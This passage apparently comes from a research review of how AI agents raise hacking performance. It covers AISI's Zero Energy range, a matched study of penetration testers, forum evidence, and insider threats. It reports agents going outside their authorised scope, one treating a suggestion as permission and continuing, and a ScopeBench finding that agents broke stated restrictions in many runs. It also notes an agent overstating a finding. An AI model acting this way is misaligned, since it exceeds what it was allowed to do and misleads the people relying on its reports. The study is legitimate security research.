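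The account is only a few sentences long and includes no count of how many engineers tried or how often the model found nothing. "No formal security training" could also describe an engineer who has learned a good deal about security at work. Anthropic was also describing its own model. But the claim is quite specific, and it is consistent with Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview developed exploits for privilege escalation on Linux and other operating systems without help. In Meta's test, no novice completed the privilege escalation phase, even on an easy practice machine.

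### A hardened network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how far an agent can get with no human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes attacks by three OpenAI models on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network where a model has to carry out a break-in from beginning to end.

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy does not contain a weak path for models to find, as AISI's earlier ranges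 did, and its designers worked through likely threats and put the design through a security review.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra had the fastest success, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour at their medians, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

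Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 74% of the time on this network. They don't show how it would do on other networks, because all the runs attacked the same design. If that design had an unusual weakness, the model could have benefited from it every time.

The gap between no successes and a perfect record may overstate the difference in ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier report from the institute, tested models on a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to attack. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish 19% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would finish 72% of the time. The same report found that models kept getting further as their computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have succeeded with more time, a larger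 budget or different prompts. The institute acknowledges this possibility, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 reports that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. This way of working was also new to the institute. Previously, an expert would have had to do this kind of work.

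OpenAI gives a model its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy results support the rating, especially on the second condition. Setting a high-level goal doesn't require knowing how to hack, so a novice could in principle do it as well as an expert.

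A novice couldn't have used these models in the same way, because the AI Security Institute tested them without their cyber safeguards. The institute warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on riskier hacking help, and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. A novice would have to get around those limits, obtain approved access, or wait for an unrestricted model to become as capable.

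### Where the models started

According to Thesis9, a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. This makes the result less informative about outsiders, for whom getting in can be the hardest part. An agent that Yu and colleagues ran by itself failed to enter an internal network.

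The mistake makes the test more relevant to insiders, although an engineer would also have working credentials. The institute plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold in it.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more possible ways in, but also more to search through. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools.

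### Nobody responding to the alarms

The network had automated security controls, but no security team was monitoring it or responding to the attack. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access on a network with active defenders.

An agent does better without an active defender because it can keep retrying failed steps. As an invented example, suppose an attack has 32 steps and each attempt at a step has a 70% chance of success. With only one attempt per step, the agent would almost never finish. With up to four, it would complete each step 99% of the time and the whole attack 77% of the time. But if each failed attempt also had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack, the agent would finish only 41% of the time. A good defender might notice successful steps too, which would lower that rate further.

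An outside evaluation of GPT-6 Astra gives some reason to think that avoiding detection remains a weak point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on its individual challenges in both network attack and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which Zero Energy didn't test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the head start in Zero Energy could explain part of the difference. Time may also matter, since half of GPT-6 Astra's successes in Zero Energy took more than 42 hours.

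The NCSC changed its advice without waiting for a test with active defenders. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's main recommendations as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Patching also removes known weaknesses that insiders could exploit, but reducing exposure to the internet does little about an agent that an employee runs from inside the network.

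## A matched comparison of 40 penetration testers, November 2026

No one directed the models that broke into Zero Energy. In ordinary use, a person can watch an agent work and tell it what to try next. To measure what a person and an agent can achieve together, Yu and colleagues had 40 people spend eight hours attacking identical copies of one network. Half of the people worked with an agent, and the rest had no AI.

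All 40 participants had practical experience of penetration testing. The study therefore shows how much an agent helps people who already know the work, and it supports only indirect conclusions about beginners.

### Twenty pairs and one network

The researchers used résumés and project records to place each person at one of four experience levels, from practical project work to extensive real-world testing. After matching and random assignment, each group had three people at the highest level, ten at the second, six at the third and one at the lowest.

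The participants with AI used Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of one of Anthropic's own models. DeepSeek (2026) announced the model in September. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that, by the company's own figures, the model outscored every listed rival on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, but trailed on some other tests. To check whether the model already had information about their scenario, Yu and colleagues asked it about six details they had withheld from participants, and it got none of them right.

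The other 20 people could not use any language model. The researchers recorded everyone's screen, so secret chatbot use is less of a worry here.

Participants received one network address and a list of what they were allowed to test. The address led to an outer zone that was open to outsiders, like a company's public website. An office network, an operations network and a core network sat behind a firewall. Participants could not reach these directly, so they first had to take over something in the outer zone and find a way through.

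Two experts rated the severity of the 128 distinct findings. They agreed on 115, and a third expert helped settle the rest. A finding earned the same points whoever reported it, so the experts couldn't favour one group at this stage. They could have favoured one earlier, when deciding which claims to accept, but they rejected a larger share of the AI group's claims (25.5% of 411) than of the other group's (about 19% of 139).

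### Eighteen pairs out of 20

People with AI scored about two and a half times as many points on average as people without it. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, with the same model and time limit.

| Measure | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
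| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Went out of scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions, total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. Yu and colleagues used a sign test to check whether luck could explain this. The test is based only on which member of each pair did better, not by how much. If AI made no difference, both members would be equally likely to do better.

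Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. The AI user loses no pairs in one of these, exactly one pair in 20 and exactly two pairs in 190. A result equally lopsided in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the test doubles the total:

p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 about once in 2,500 studies. Even 15 wins out of 20 would have passed the usual 5% significance threshold.

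The sign test suits these data because a few extreme scores can't decide the result. One person in the group without AI scored 158, which was 30% of that group's points, while the other 19 averaged just under 20. However, the test doesn't estimate how large the benefit was.

RAND's trial had almost four times as many participants and found no clear effect on completing whole attacks. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants used a newer model that could run its own commands, and the effect was large. Matching participants also removed some of the variation between them, and a points score gives more information than a record of who finished.

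The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the 20 people without it may have been working without their usual tools. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 95% had used language models for this work in the past year. If the participants had similar habits, those without AI may have done worse than equally experienced testers who had never relied on it.

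The highest score still came from someone in the group without AI. That group also made 16 findings that nobody with AI did, including 11 in the two most serious categories. Two of the three people who reached the internal networks without AI got in through a gateway device. Only one person's agent tried that route, on explicit instructions, and it failed.

The people with AI attacked in much more similar ways. Of the 13 who got into the internal networks, 12 entered through the same finance application. Fixing that application would have closed this route, although some of them might have found another.

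### Past the outer zone

All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 with the agent got further, compared with three of the 20 without AI, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% interval very roughly 25 to 75). The paper reports no significance test for this difference, but an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.02 or lower, however the successes were distributed among the pairs.

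Testers who got in reached about the same number of machines, an average of 7.8 with AI and 8.0 without it. These similar averages could hide a benefit from AI after entry, as with the later questions in RAND's trial, because the 13 who got in with AI probably included weaker testers who couldn't have done so without it.

The result for the agent running alone is harder to interpret, because it scored 76, more than the average for people using it, but earned all its points in the outer zone. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together can make progress that is difficult for either alone.

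The only evidence for the agent's half of that claim is a single run of the agent alone. Seven of the 20 people who used the agent also failed to reach an internal machine. If the agent alone could get in as often as they did, 65% of the time, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per person, about 5% of participants' pay, so 20 runs at that price would have cost about $150.

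The failure is unsurprising given other research. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents often handle separate stages well but lose track of passwords, routes and permissions between them. On one benchmark, agents completed the full sequence only 31% of the time. However, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in three. How well an agent works alone evidently depends a great deal on its design. It also seems to depend on its model, since the stronger models in the AI Security Institute's test needed no direction.

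### Directing and restraining the agent

Everyone with AI began by giving the agent the overall goal and the limits of the test. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, ranging from 8 to 182 times per person. The median was 44, or about one intervention every 11 minutes.

In 48% of the interventions, people told the agent what to do next, for example by choosing a target or a method. In another 21%, they restricted the agent or stopped what it was doing. They also supplied information, approved the agent's proposals and asked it to check its work, but they corrected an error only 40 times.

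Most interventions left the agent on the path it was already following, but 31% moved it to a different one. Changing paths could matter a great deal with only eight hours available. The agent running alone kept working on a website management system in the outer zone and never got further. One participant's agent began on the same system and stalled, so the participant sent it back to the finance application, and it then reached the internal network. Another participant stopped a slow attempt to guess passwords and moved the agent on to other targets.

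People also decided when to give up. One agent reported that it had run out of approaches. Its user told it to search more widely, and the agent found another foothold and reached internal machines. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped looking for a way further in.

A novice could easily have told the agent to keep trying, but other interventions drew on experience. One participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and gained full control of the machine. Yu and colleagues sorted interventions by purpose, not by the skill they required, so the share that a novice could have made is unknown.

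People who intervened more tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70). This doesn't prove that intervening raised their scores, because an agent that is making progress gives its user more to respond to, and the largest share of interventions (31%) came after people had gained a foothold and were trying to extend the attack. Of two participants whose agents processed about the same amount of text, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But the link was far from reliable. A third participant scored 126 with only 27 interventions, though that agent processed about three times as much text.

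The people also helped by checking claims. One agent described a suspected flaw in a password-reset feature as an account takeover, although it had never reset a password or logged in. Another participant submitted an AI-assisted report that attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. An intruder wouldn't need to write a report, but could waste time by wrongly believing that they controlled an account or machine. Agents also corrected people, as when one noticed that its user had misread some network information.

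This mix of delegation and supervision is common in professional work. Of the survey respondents who used language models, 87% said that some human intervention was still necessary. Similarly, research by the security industry body CREST found that 81% of firms offering penetration tests based on realistic threats had moved beyond experimenting with AI but gave it limited autonomy (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*).

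### Out-of-scope actions

Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went outside the authorised part of the network at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Yu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00098, which equals 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵, the result of a sign test on a 14-to-1 split. So in 14 pairs only the person with AI did this, and in one pair only the person without it did. In the other five pairs, both did or neither did.

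Four people took 87% of the AI group's 505 out-of-scope actions, between 85 and 133 each. Another 11 took between 1 and 11 each. Excluding the four and their matched partners, 11 of 16 people with AI took out-of-scope actions, compared with 2 of 16 without it, so the difference between the groups doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

People with AI also got further into the network, where they may have come across more off-limits machines. This can't be the whole explanation, because at least two of the 15 had no findings on internal machines. The agent running alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without getting past the outer zone.

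Agents acted outside the permitted area even when they had clear instructions at the start. One participant asked the agent to test the connection to two permitted parts of the network. The agent found another part, which was off limits, and tested that too. In another case, the agent suggested testing an off-limits network next and the participant selected it. The agent treated this as permission and carried on even after recognising that the network wasn't on the original list. A third agent refused to test forbidden networks but acted outside the permitted area later in the same session.

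Other agents behave similarly. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated restriction. The agents broke it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the tasks offered no permitted way to succeed. Writing the restriction in formal language made no consistent difference. In 331 of the 558 runs with a violation, the agent never submitted the flag, so a supervisor who checked only the final answer would have missed most of the violations.

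An intruder has no authorised scope to respect, but contacting machines unrelated to the goal could still get them noticed, because each contact is another chance to leave a trace. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues did not measure how many of these actions would have set off an alarm. The four people with the most out-of-scope actions averaged one every four to six minutes, and a single counted action could be a scan of an entire section of the network.

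The participants had no reason to avoid detection, and someone who did might control the agent more tightly. Five of the people with AI never went out of scope, so it is possible to keep an agent within limits for eight hours. Telling it to be stealthy may not be enough. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking agent that instruction, but it still generated so many alerts that a defending agent readily detected it.

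### Whether the less experienced gained more

If AI levels skill, the gap between the person with AI and the person without it should be largest in the least experienced pairs. Yu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and readers can't make it from the paper's appendices. One appendix gives the number of people at each level of experience, and another charts every participant's score beside their partner's, but the chart doesn't show each pair's level of experience.

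Publishing the labels would help but probably wouldn't settle the matter, because each group had only one person at the lowest level and six at the next level up. Scores among people with the same AI ranged from 12 or less to 135, so the difference between the seven less experienced pairs and the 13 more experienced ones would have to be very large to stand out from chance.

Even the lowest level required practical project experience, which an ordinary software engineer is unlikely to have. Adding a group of novices who used the same agent would directly test how well such people do with it, and this network would be a hard test. Seventeen of the 20 experienced testers without AI never got past the outer zone, so novices who regularly got past it with an agent would be outperforming most unaided professionals on that measure.

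## Why the studies disagree, and whether novices reached expert level

AI helped Yu and colleagues' experienced testers a great deal, but RAND's trial found no clear effect on whole attacks, and Meta's test found no significant effect at all. The human studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| Study and date | Participants | AI tool | Task | Comparison | Main result | Did experts do the same task? |
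|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2024 | 31 novices, 31 experts | Llama 3 chatbot | Take over an easy machine in one hour | Same people without AI, always first | Novices completed 22% more phases (not significant) | Yes |
| Basque and colleagues, 2024–25 | 24 novices, 24 experts | Chatbot and decompiler features | Explain a weakness in a program | Same people without AI on another program | Novices' understanding rate rose 98.55% | Yes |
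| Schachner and Wachter, 2024–25 | One novice | Agent | Five competition challenges | 29 past competitors | Solved four | At least one did |
| Che and colleagues, mid-2025 models | 38 novices | Code written by models | Eight tasks | Attempts with only the internet | 0.88 more steps | No |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 41 players, mostly undergraduates | Claude chatbot | 17 challenges in 24 hours | None | No uplift figure | Three did, with AI |
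| Aguirre and colleagues, September 2025 to January 2026 | 157 novices and technical participants | Five models as chatbots | Three attack chains in eight hours | Randomised groups without AI | Novices gained 18 points on the easiest chain; effects generally not significant | No |
| Hack The Box, November 2025 | 1,078 teams | Agents | 36 challenges in 72 hours | Self-selected human-only teams | Solve rate of 27% against 16% among teams with at least one solve | Unknown |
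| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | 40 experienced testers | Agent | Open-ended penetration test in eight hours | Matched, randomised group without AI | Mean score of 65.95 against 26.75 | Yes, but no novices did |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All four that compared groups of novices with and without AI measured better performance with AI. They differ mainly in the size of the gain and in whether the study was large enough to distinguish it from chance.

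Even the contrast between RAND's trial and Yu and colleagues' study could be partly due to chance. With AI, novices' completion rate on RAND's easiest chain rose by 18 percentage points, while the share of testers who reached an internal machine in Yu and colleagues' study rose by 50. If RAND had 39 novices in each group and their rate rose from 30% to 48%, the margin of error on that 32-point difference would be about 34 points either way. On RAND's harder chains, almost nobody finished with or without AI, so the gain was close to zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between that and a 50-point gain.

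### Models, tools, tasks and people

Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation because it varied within RAND's trial while the models, time limit and participant pool stayed the same. The chains may also have differed in subject, but the pattern is what we would expect if the harder chains were too hard for any benefit from AI to show.

The same help can produce very different gains depending on how hard a task is. Suppose AI triples a person's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

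| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

A study would find a lot of uplift with a moderately hard task, but almost none with a very hard or very easy one.

Whether the AI advantage grows or shrinks with difficulty can depend on how it is measured. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives solve rates of 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams on "very easy" challenges, and 20.1% and 5.9% on "easy" ones. The AI teams' lead therefore grew from 2.2 times the human-only rate to 3.4 times, but shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. The company uses ratios and concludes that the advantage peaks at 3.89 times on medium challenges, then falls to 2.97 on hard ones. In percentage points, the advantage may well have peaked on the "very easy" challenges.

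Stronger models clearly matter when AI works alone. Tang and colleagues' best agent lost more than three-quarters of its points when it ran on a weaker model. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in the six months between the newest models in RAND's trial and Opus 4.6, which RAND used in its re-test.

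The software around the model can matter just as much, since another of their agents did far worse with the same model. These comparisons show what models and agents can do alone. No study has randomly given some people a chatbot and others an agent that runs the same model, so the separate effects of the model and the software on human performance are unknown.

The models, the tool and the operators all changed between RAND's trial and its re-test, so we can't separate the effect of each change using its two reports. RAND has results for only two of the eight possible combinations of old and new models, tools and operators.

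RAND could easily test one of the missing combinations by running Claude Code with Opus 4.1, one of the models in the original trial, on the same challenges. If it solved most of them, the switch to an agent was probably the main reason for the improvement. If it failed, the newer models were necessary. The test would need no participants, and Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 on the whole re-test.

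Differences in time limits explain less of the disagreement. Participants had eight hours in both RAND's trial and Yu and colleagues' study, and the agent in the re-test needed less than one hour per challenge. Meta's one-hour limit may well have hidden some benefit from AI, but RAND's participants still failed the harder chains in eight hours.

The effect of refusals is harder to assess because no study varied them, and the two studies whose models rarely refused, Meta's and Yu and colleagues', had very different results. In RAND's re-test, publicly available models solved every exercise, so the models' restrictions didn't prevent success there, at least for the people who wrote RAND's prompts.

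Participants' starting skill alone doesn't explain the results. Experts gained little or nothing from chatbots in Meta's test and in Basque and colleagues' study, but experienced testers gained a lot from an agent. Findings in the two most serious categories accounted for 78% of the gap between the testers' average scores with and without AI. Experience may limit what people gain from a chatbot that answers their questions but not from an agent that does the work, though this is a guess because the tasks also differed.

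In Yu and colleagues' survey, only 8.8% of the professional testers who used language models relied mainly on a chat interface, while 54.1% relied mainly on general coding agents.

Better models and the move to agents, taken together, probably explain most of the difference between the 2025 trials and the 2026 results.

### Three meanings of "expert level"

In the weakest sense, novices reach expert level if they match experts on one subtask. Basque and colleagues tested this directly, and novices with AI came close to experts in speed, though probably not in how much they understood.

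How people used the AI also mattered, even on this one subtask. The ten participants who did worst with AI averaged 3.43 questions per function, while the ten who did best averaged 1.71. Nine of the best ten generally asked all their questions about a function the first time they looked at it. Asking repeatedly may have wasted time, or people may have asked again because they were stuck. One expert in the study worried that novices with AI "would reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

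A stronger meaning of "expert level" is that novices can finish a task that only experts could finish before. RAND's re-test comes closest to showing this, since the agent solved challenges that nearly all the trial's participants had failed to solve. But the trial had no expert group, and no novice operated the agent.

Individual cases fill part of this gap. The overnight exploit by Anthropic's engineers and Otto's result with the WordPress flaw would normally have required a specialist. The systems engineer in Schachner and Wachter's study is weaker evidence, because competitors who called themselves intermediate had solved the same hard challenge.

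In the strictest sense, reaching expert level means performing like an expert on unfamiliar work, where nobody has told the novices which target to attack or whether a solution exists. This work requires choosing a promising route, noticing when a result makes no sense and deciding when to give up. No study has tested whether novices with AI can do this reliably. Yu and colleagues gave people this kind of work, but all the participants had done such work before.

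Hack The Box warns that AI gives beginners a "productivity illusion", in which they produce more without becoming more skilled. This is plausible, but the company recorded which challenges teams solved and didn't test what they had learned. To measure learning, researchers would have to take the AI away and give people a new challenge. Testing what novices can achieve with AI would also require a new challenge, but with the AI still available.

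*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI working alone. A hacking study with the same four groups could show whether novices with AI matched unaided experts and whether the novices added anything to what the AI could do alone. A fifth group, experts with AI, would show whether expertise still gave an advantage when everyone had the same tool, but none of the hacking studies has all five groups.

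### Whether AI levels skill

Skill levelling is a more modest claim than reaching expert level, because it only requires weaker performers to gain more than stronger ones. Novices improved more than experts in Meta's test and in Basque and colleagues' study, and more than technical participants on RAND's easiest chain. But Meta's result could be due to the order of the two hours, and none of the three studies convincingly showed that the difference between the groups' gains was not due to chance.

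RAND's pattern could also appear if AI helped both groups equally. Suppose 30% of novices and 90% of technical participants would finish the easiest chain unaided, and AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 2.15. The novices' rate would rise to 48% and the technical participants' to 95%, the same gains of 18 and 5 points as in the trial. These unaided rates are invented, but the interpretation of the trial depends on the real ones. If technical participants had started at 50%, the same multiplier would have given them 18 points too, so a gain of only 5 would be much better evidence of levelling.

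In Hack The Box's figures, AI seems to have narrowed the gap between strong and weak teams in solve rate, but it widened the gap in speed. The AI teams' lead in solve rate was smallest among the top teams. Among all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as teams without AI, rising to 2.9 times in the top 10% and 4.1 times in the top 5%. IT Brief New Zealand reported that lower-ranked teams were slower with AI than without it.

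The two measures are compatible. If the best human-only teams solve half of the challenges, no AI team can have more than twice their solve rate, but it can still be many times faster. This ceiling may be getting more important. Pogorelec reports that in the company's separate contest for corporate teams, 15 teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from two in 2024 and three in 2025, although the challenges also changed.

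A bigger problem is that Hack The Box ranked teams by their contest results. Testing for levelling requires measuring people's skill before they get the AI. Otherwise, a weak team that became strong by using AI would be counted as a strong team, and the data would not show the levelling.

AI may well narrow differences in skill on small, well-defined tasks and widen them on longer ones, where people have to direct an agent and notice its mistakes. This would fit both the reverse engineering results and the large differences among Yu and colleagues' testers. However, no study has compared the two kinds of task with the same people, and the evidence that AI narrows differences is so far suggestive at best.

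### Crime forums and a biology laboratory

If AI were turning many novices into capable hackers, there should be some sign of it in the forums where aspiring criminals talk. Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for such signs in 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to 10 December 2025 (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, 2026). They later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads.

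The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little evidence that it had lowered the skill needed for hacking. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, while beginners got less from AI than from scripts others had written. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. By early 2026, forum users were adopting Claude widely for coding, but newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. People mostly used agents for dull administrative work and for running bots.

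The researchers closely read more than 3,000 threads from the original sample, which was important because the AI model they used to help select threads classified their content poorly. The model labelled 106 threads as about overcoming a barrier, but its specific labels were almost always wrong.

The forum study measures practical benefit rather than scores in an exercise, so the lack of benefit it found is compatible with large uplift in the trials. A criminal who can download a working script may gain little from an AI that writes a similar one, even if the AI would greatly improve that person's score in a trial. An engineer trying to get past a company's own systems, for which no ready-made script exists, might benefit more from AI.

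Data from open forums also leave out invitation-only groups and people who keep their methods private. Hughes and colleagues argue that a breakthrough would still have led to guides or tools for sale, which is reasonable for a method that has had time to spread. But their data end only about five months after Opus 4.6 was released, and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September 2026. The study is good evidence that chatbots didn't transform hacking by novices, but weaker evidence about agents.

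The second check comes from biology, where *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also found no significant effect from models of about the same age as those in RAND's trial. The 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, so a short time limit probably doesn't explain the result. The organisers' summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 steps but was no more likely to complete the full set of core tasks. The step results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the same people attempted many of the steps and a slightly stronger group would tend to lead on most of them. Still, they resemble the hacking results, where AI's effect on progress was clearer than its effect on completion.

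Novices did much better with AI in the other biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where all the work was on a computer. Hacking is also computer work, so large gains are more plausible than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. One wrong step can stop an attack, just as it can ruin an experiment. But the laboratory novices had to carry out every step themselves, whereas a hacking agent can run the commands, detect that one has failed and try again.

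## Whether the results carry over to engineers and internal security controls

An engineer who wanted to misuse a company's systems could use the same agents as the people in these studies, but would start from a different place and face different obstacles. The argument that the results apply anyway has four steps:

1. AI raises non-experts' success on hacking tasks.
2. It raises their success to expert level.
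3. Those tasks resemble getting around a company's internal security controls.
4. Ordinary engineers with AI could therefore get around those controls as an expert would.

There is fairly good evidence that AI improves performance, especially for agents. Whether it brings novices to expert level depends on how "expert level" is defined, and no study has shown that it does so on unfamiliar work. But a company could have a problem even if its engineers stayed well below that level, because a control fails when anyone gets past it. If the company has given its engineers wider access than it meant to, and an agent can find the mistake overnight, the engineer's own hacking skill hardly matters.

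The resemblance between the tasks and the controls matters more, and none of the studies of people with AI tested it.

### What an engineer has that the participants lacked

Most participants in the attack exercises started without an account on the target, while an engineer already has one on at least some of the company's machines. In the earlier example of a four-step attack with a 70% chance of success at each step, someone who can skip the first three steps succeeds 70% of the time instead of 24%.

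A head start raises an engineer's chance of success but could lower the uplift, because AI would have fewer early steps to help with. A company should care mainly about how likely an engineer with AI is to succeed, since the uplift measures only how much AI adds to that likelihood.

Engineers also know things that Yu and colleagues' testers had to find out within eight hours, such as which systems hold valuable data and how they connect. They can often read the source code and internal documentation.

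Programming skill helps when an agent gets stuck, as it did for the systems engineer in Schachner and Wachter's study. Meta's employees were probably the participants most like a company's engineers, but they had only an old chatbot.

An engineer also has weeks, instead of hours, to work on an attack. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have stopped those attacks. Someone who works at a company for years can try again whenever a better model comes out.

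### What the participants had that an engineer lacks

The designers of a CTF put a weakness in every target. A real company may have no usable weakness between an engineer and the data they want, or it may have several. To estimate an agent's success rate at real companies, one would have to multiply its rate in the exercise by the chance that such a weakness exists. If 30% of companies have one and the agent finds it 90% of the time, the agent would succeed at 27% of companies. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into Zero Energy, where the designers had tried not to leave a weak path. This suggests that careful design doesn't guarantee safety, but Zero Energy is only one network.

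The exercises also lacked an active defender. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests of attack alone don't measure. They add that tests with defenders cost much more to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An engineer with an agent might get past one company's security team and fail against another's, so even a good test wouldn't produce a figure that applies to every company.

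The participants faced no penalty for being noticed, but an employee works under a named account and could lose their job or face prosecution after a single attempt. This makes the benefit of extra time less clear. If each day of probing had a 3% chance of setting off an alarm that someone investigated, an engineer would have a 54% chance of going undetected for 20 working days. At 10% a day, the chance would fall to 12%. Fear of punishment may also keep many capable people from trying, and the exercises can't measure this because their participants have permission to attack.

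Finally, participants knew what they were looking for. This difference is probably smaller, since an engineer may know exactly which database to go after. But the engineer doesn't know whether there is any way to reach it, and so has to judge when to give up.

An engineer's advantages mostly make it easier to gain access, while the absence of defenders and penalties in the studies mostly matters once an attack leaves traces, so these differences don't simply cancel out. The studies are therefore better evidence about controls that block people than about controls that detect them.

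### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

The exercise closest to an engineer's position is one the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform. They worked on a staging version, which is a separate copy for testing changes and held no real data. The findings applied equally to the version that staff use.

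The teams assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. The attacker's goals were to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. They tried three methods:

- A commercial coding agent reviewed the source code for security problems.
- An autonomous agent, starting with a researcher's access, tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
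- A security researcher directed a commercial coding agent, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the best leads by hand.

The source code review took the least effort to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". However, an experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of these problems were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others had protections elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive of the three methods.

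A malicious engineer would also have to sort real flaws from false leads, and each false lead tested on a live system could set off an alarm. The engineer's knowledge of the company's code would complement the model's knowledge of attacks, since the engineer might recognise at once that a supposed flaw was harmless. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers for this sorting, so a recent hire might not be much better at it than the model.

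Both methods that let a model act on the running system found a serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could exploit it to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. The attack required five steps. One model found it for under £150, and AI use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

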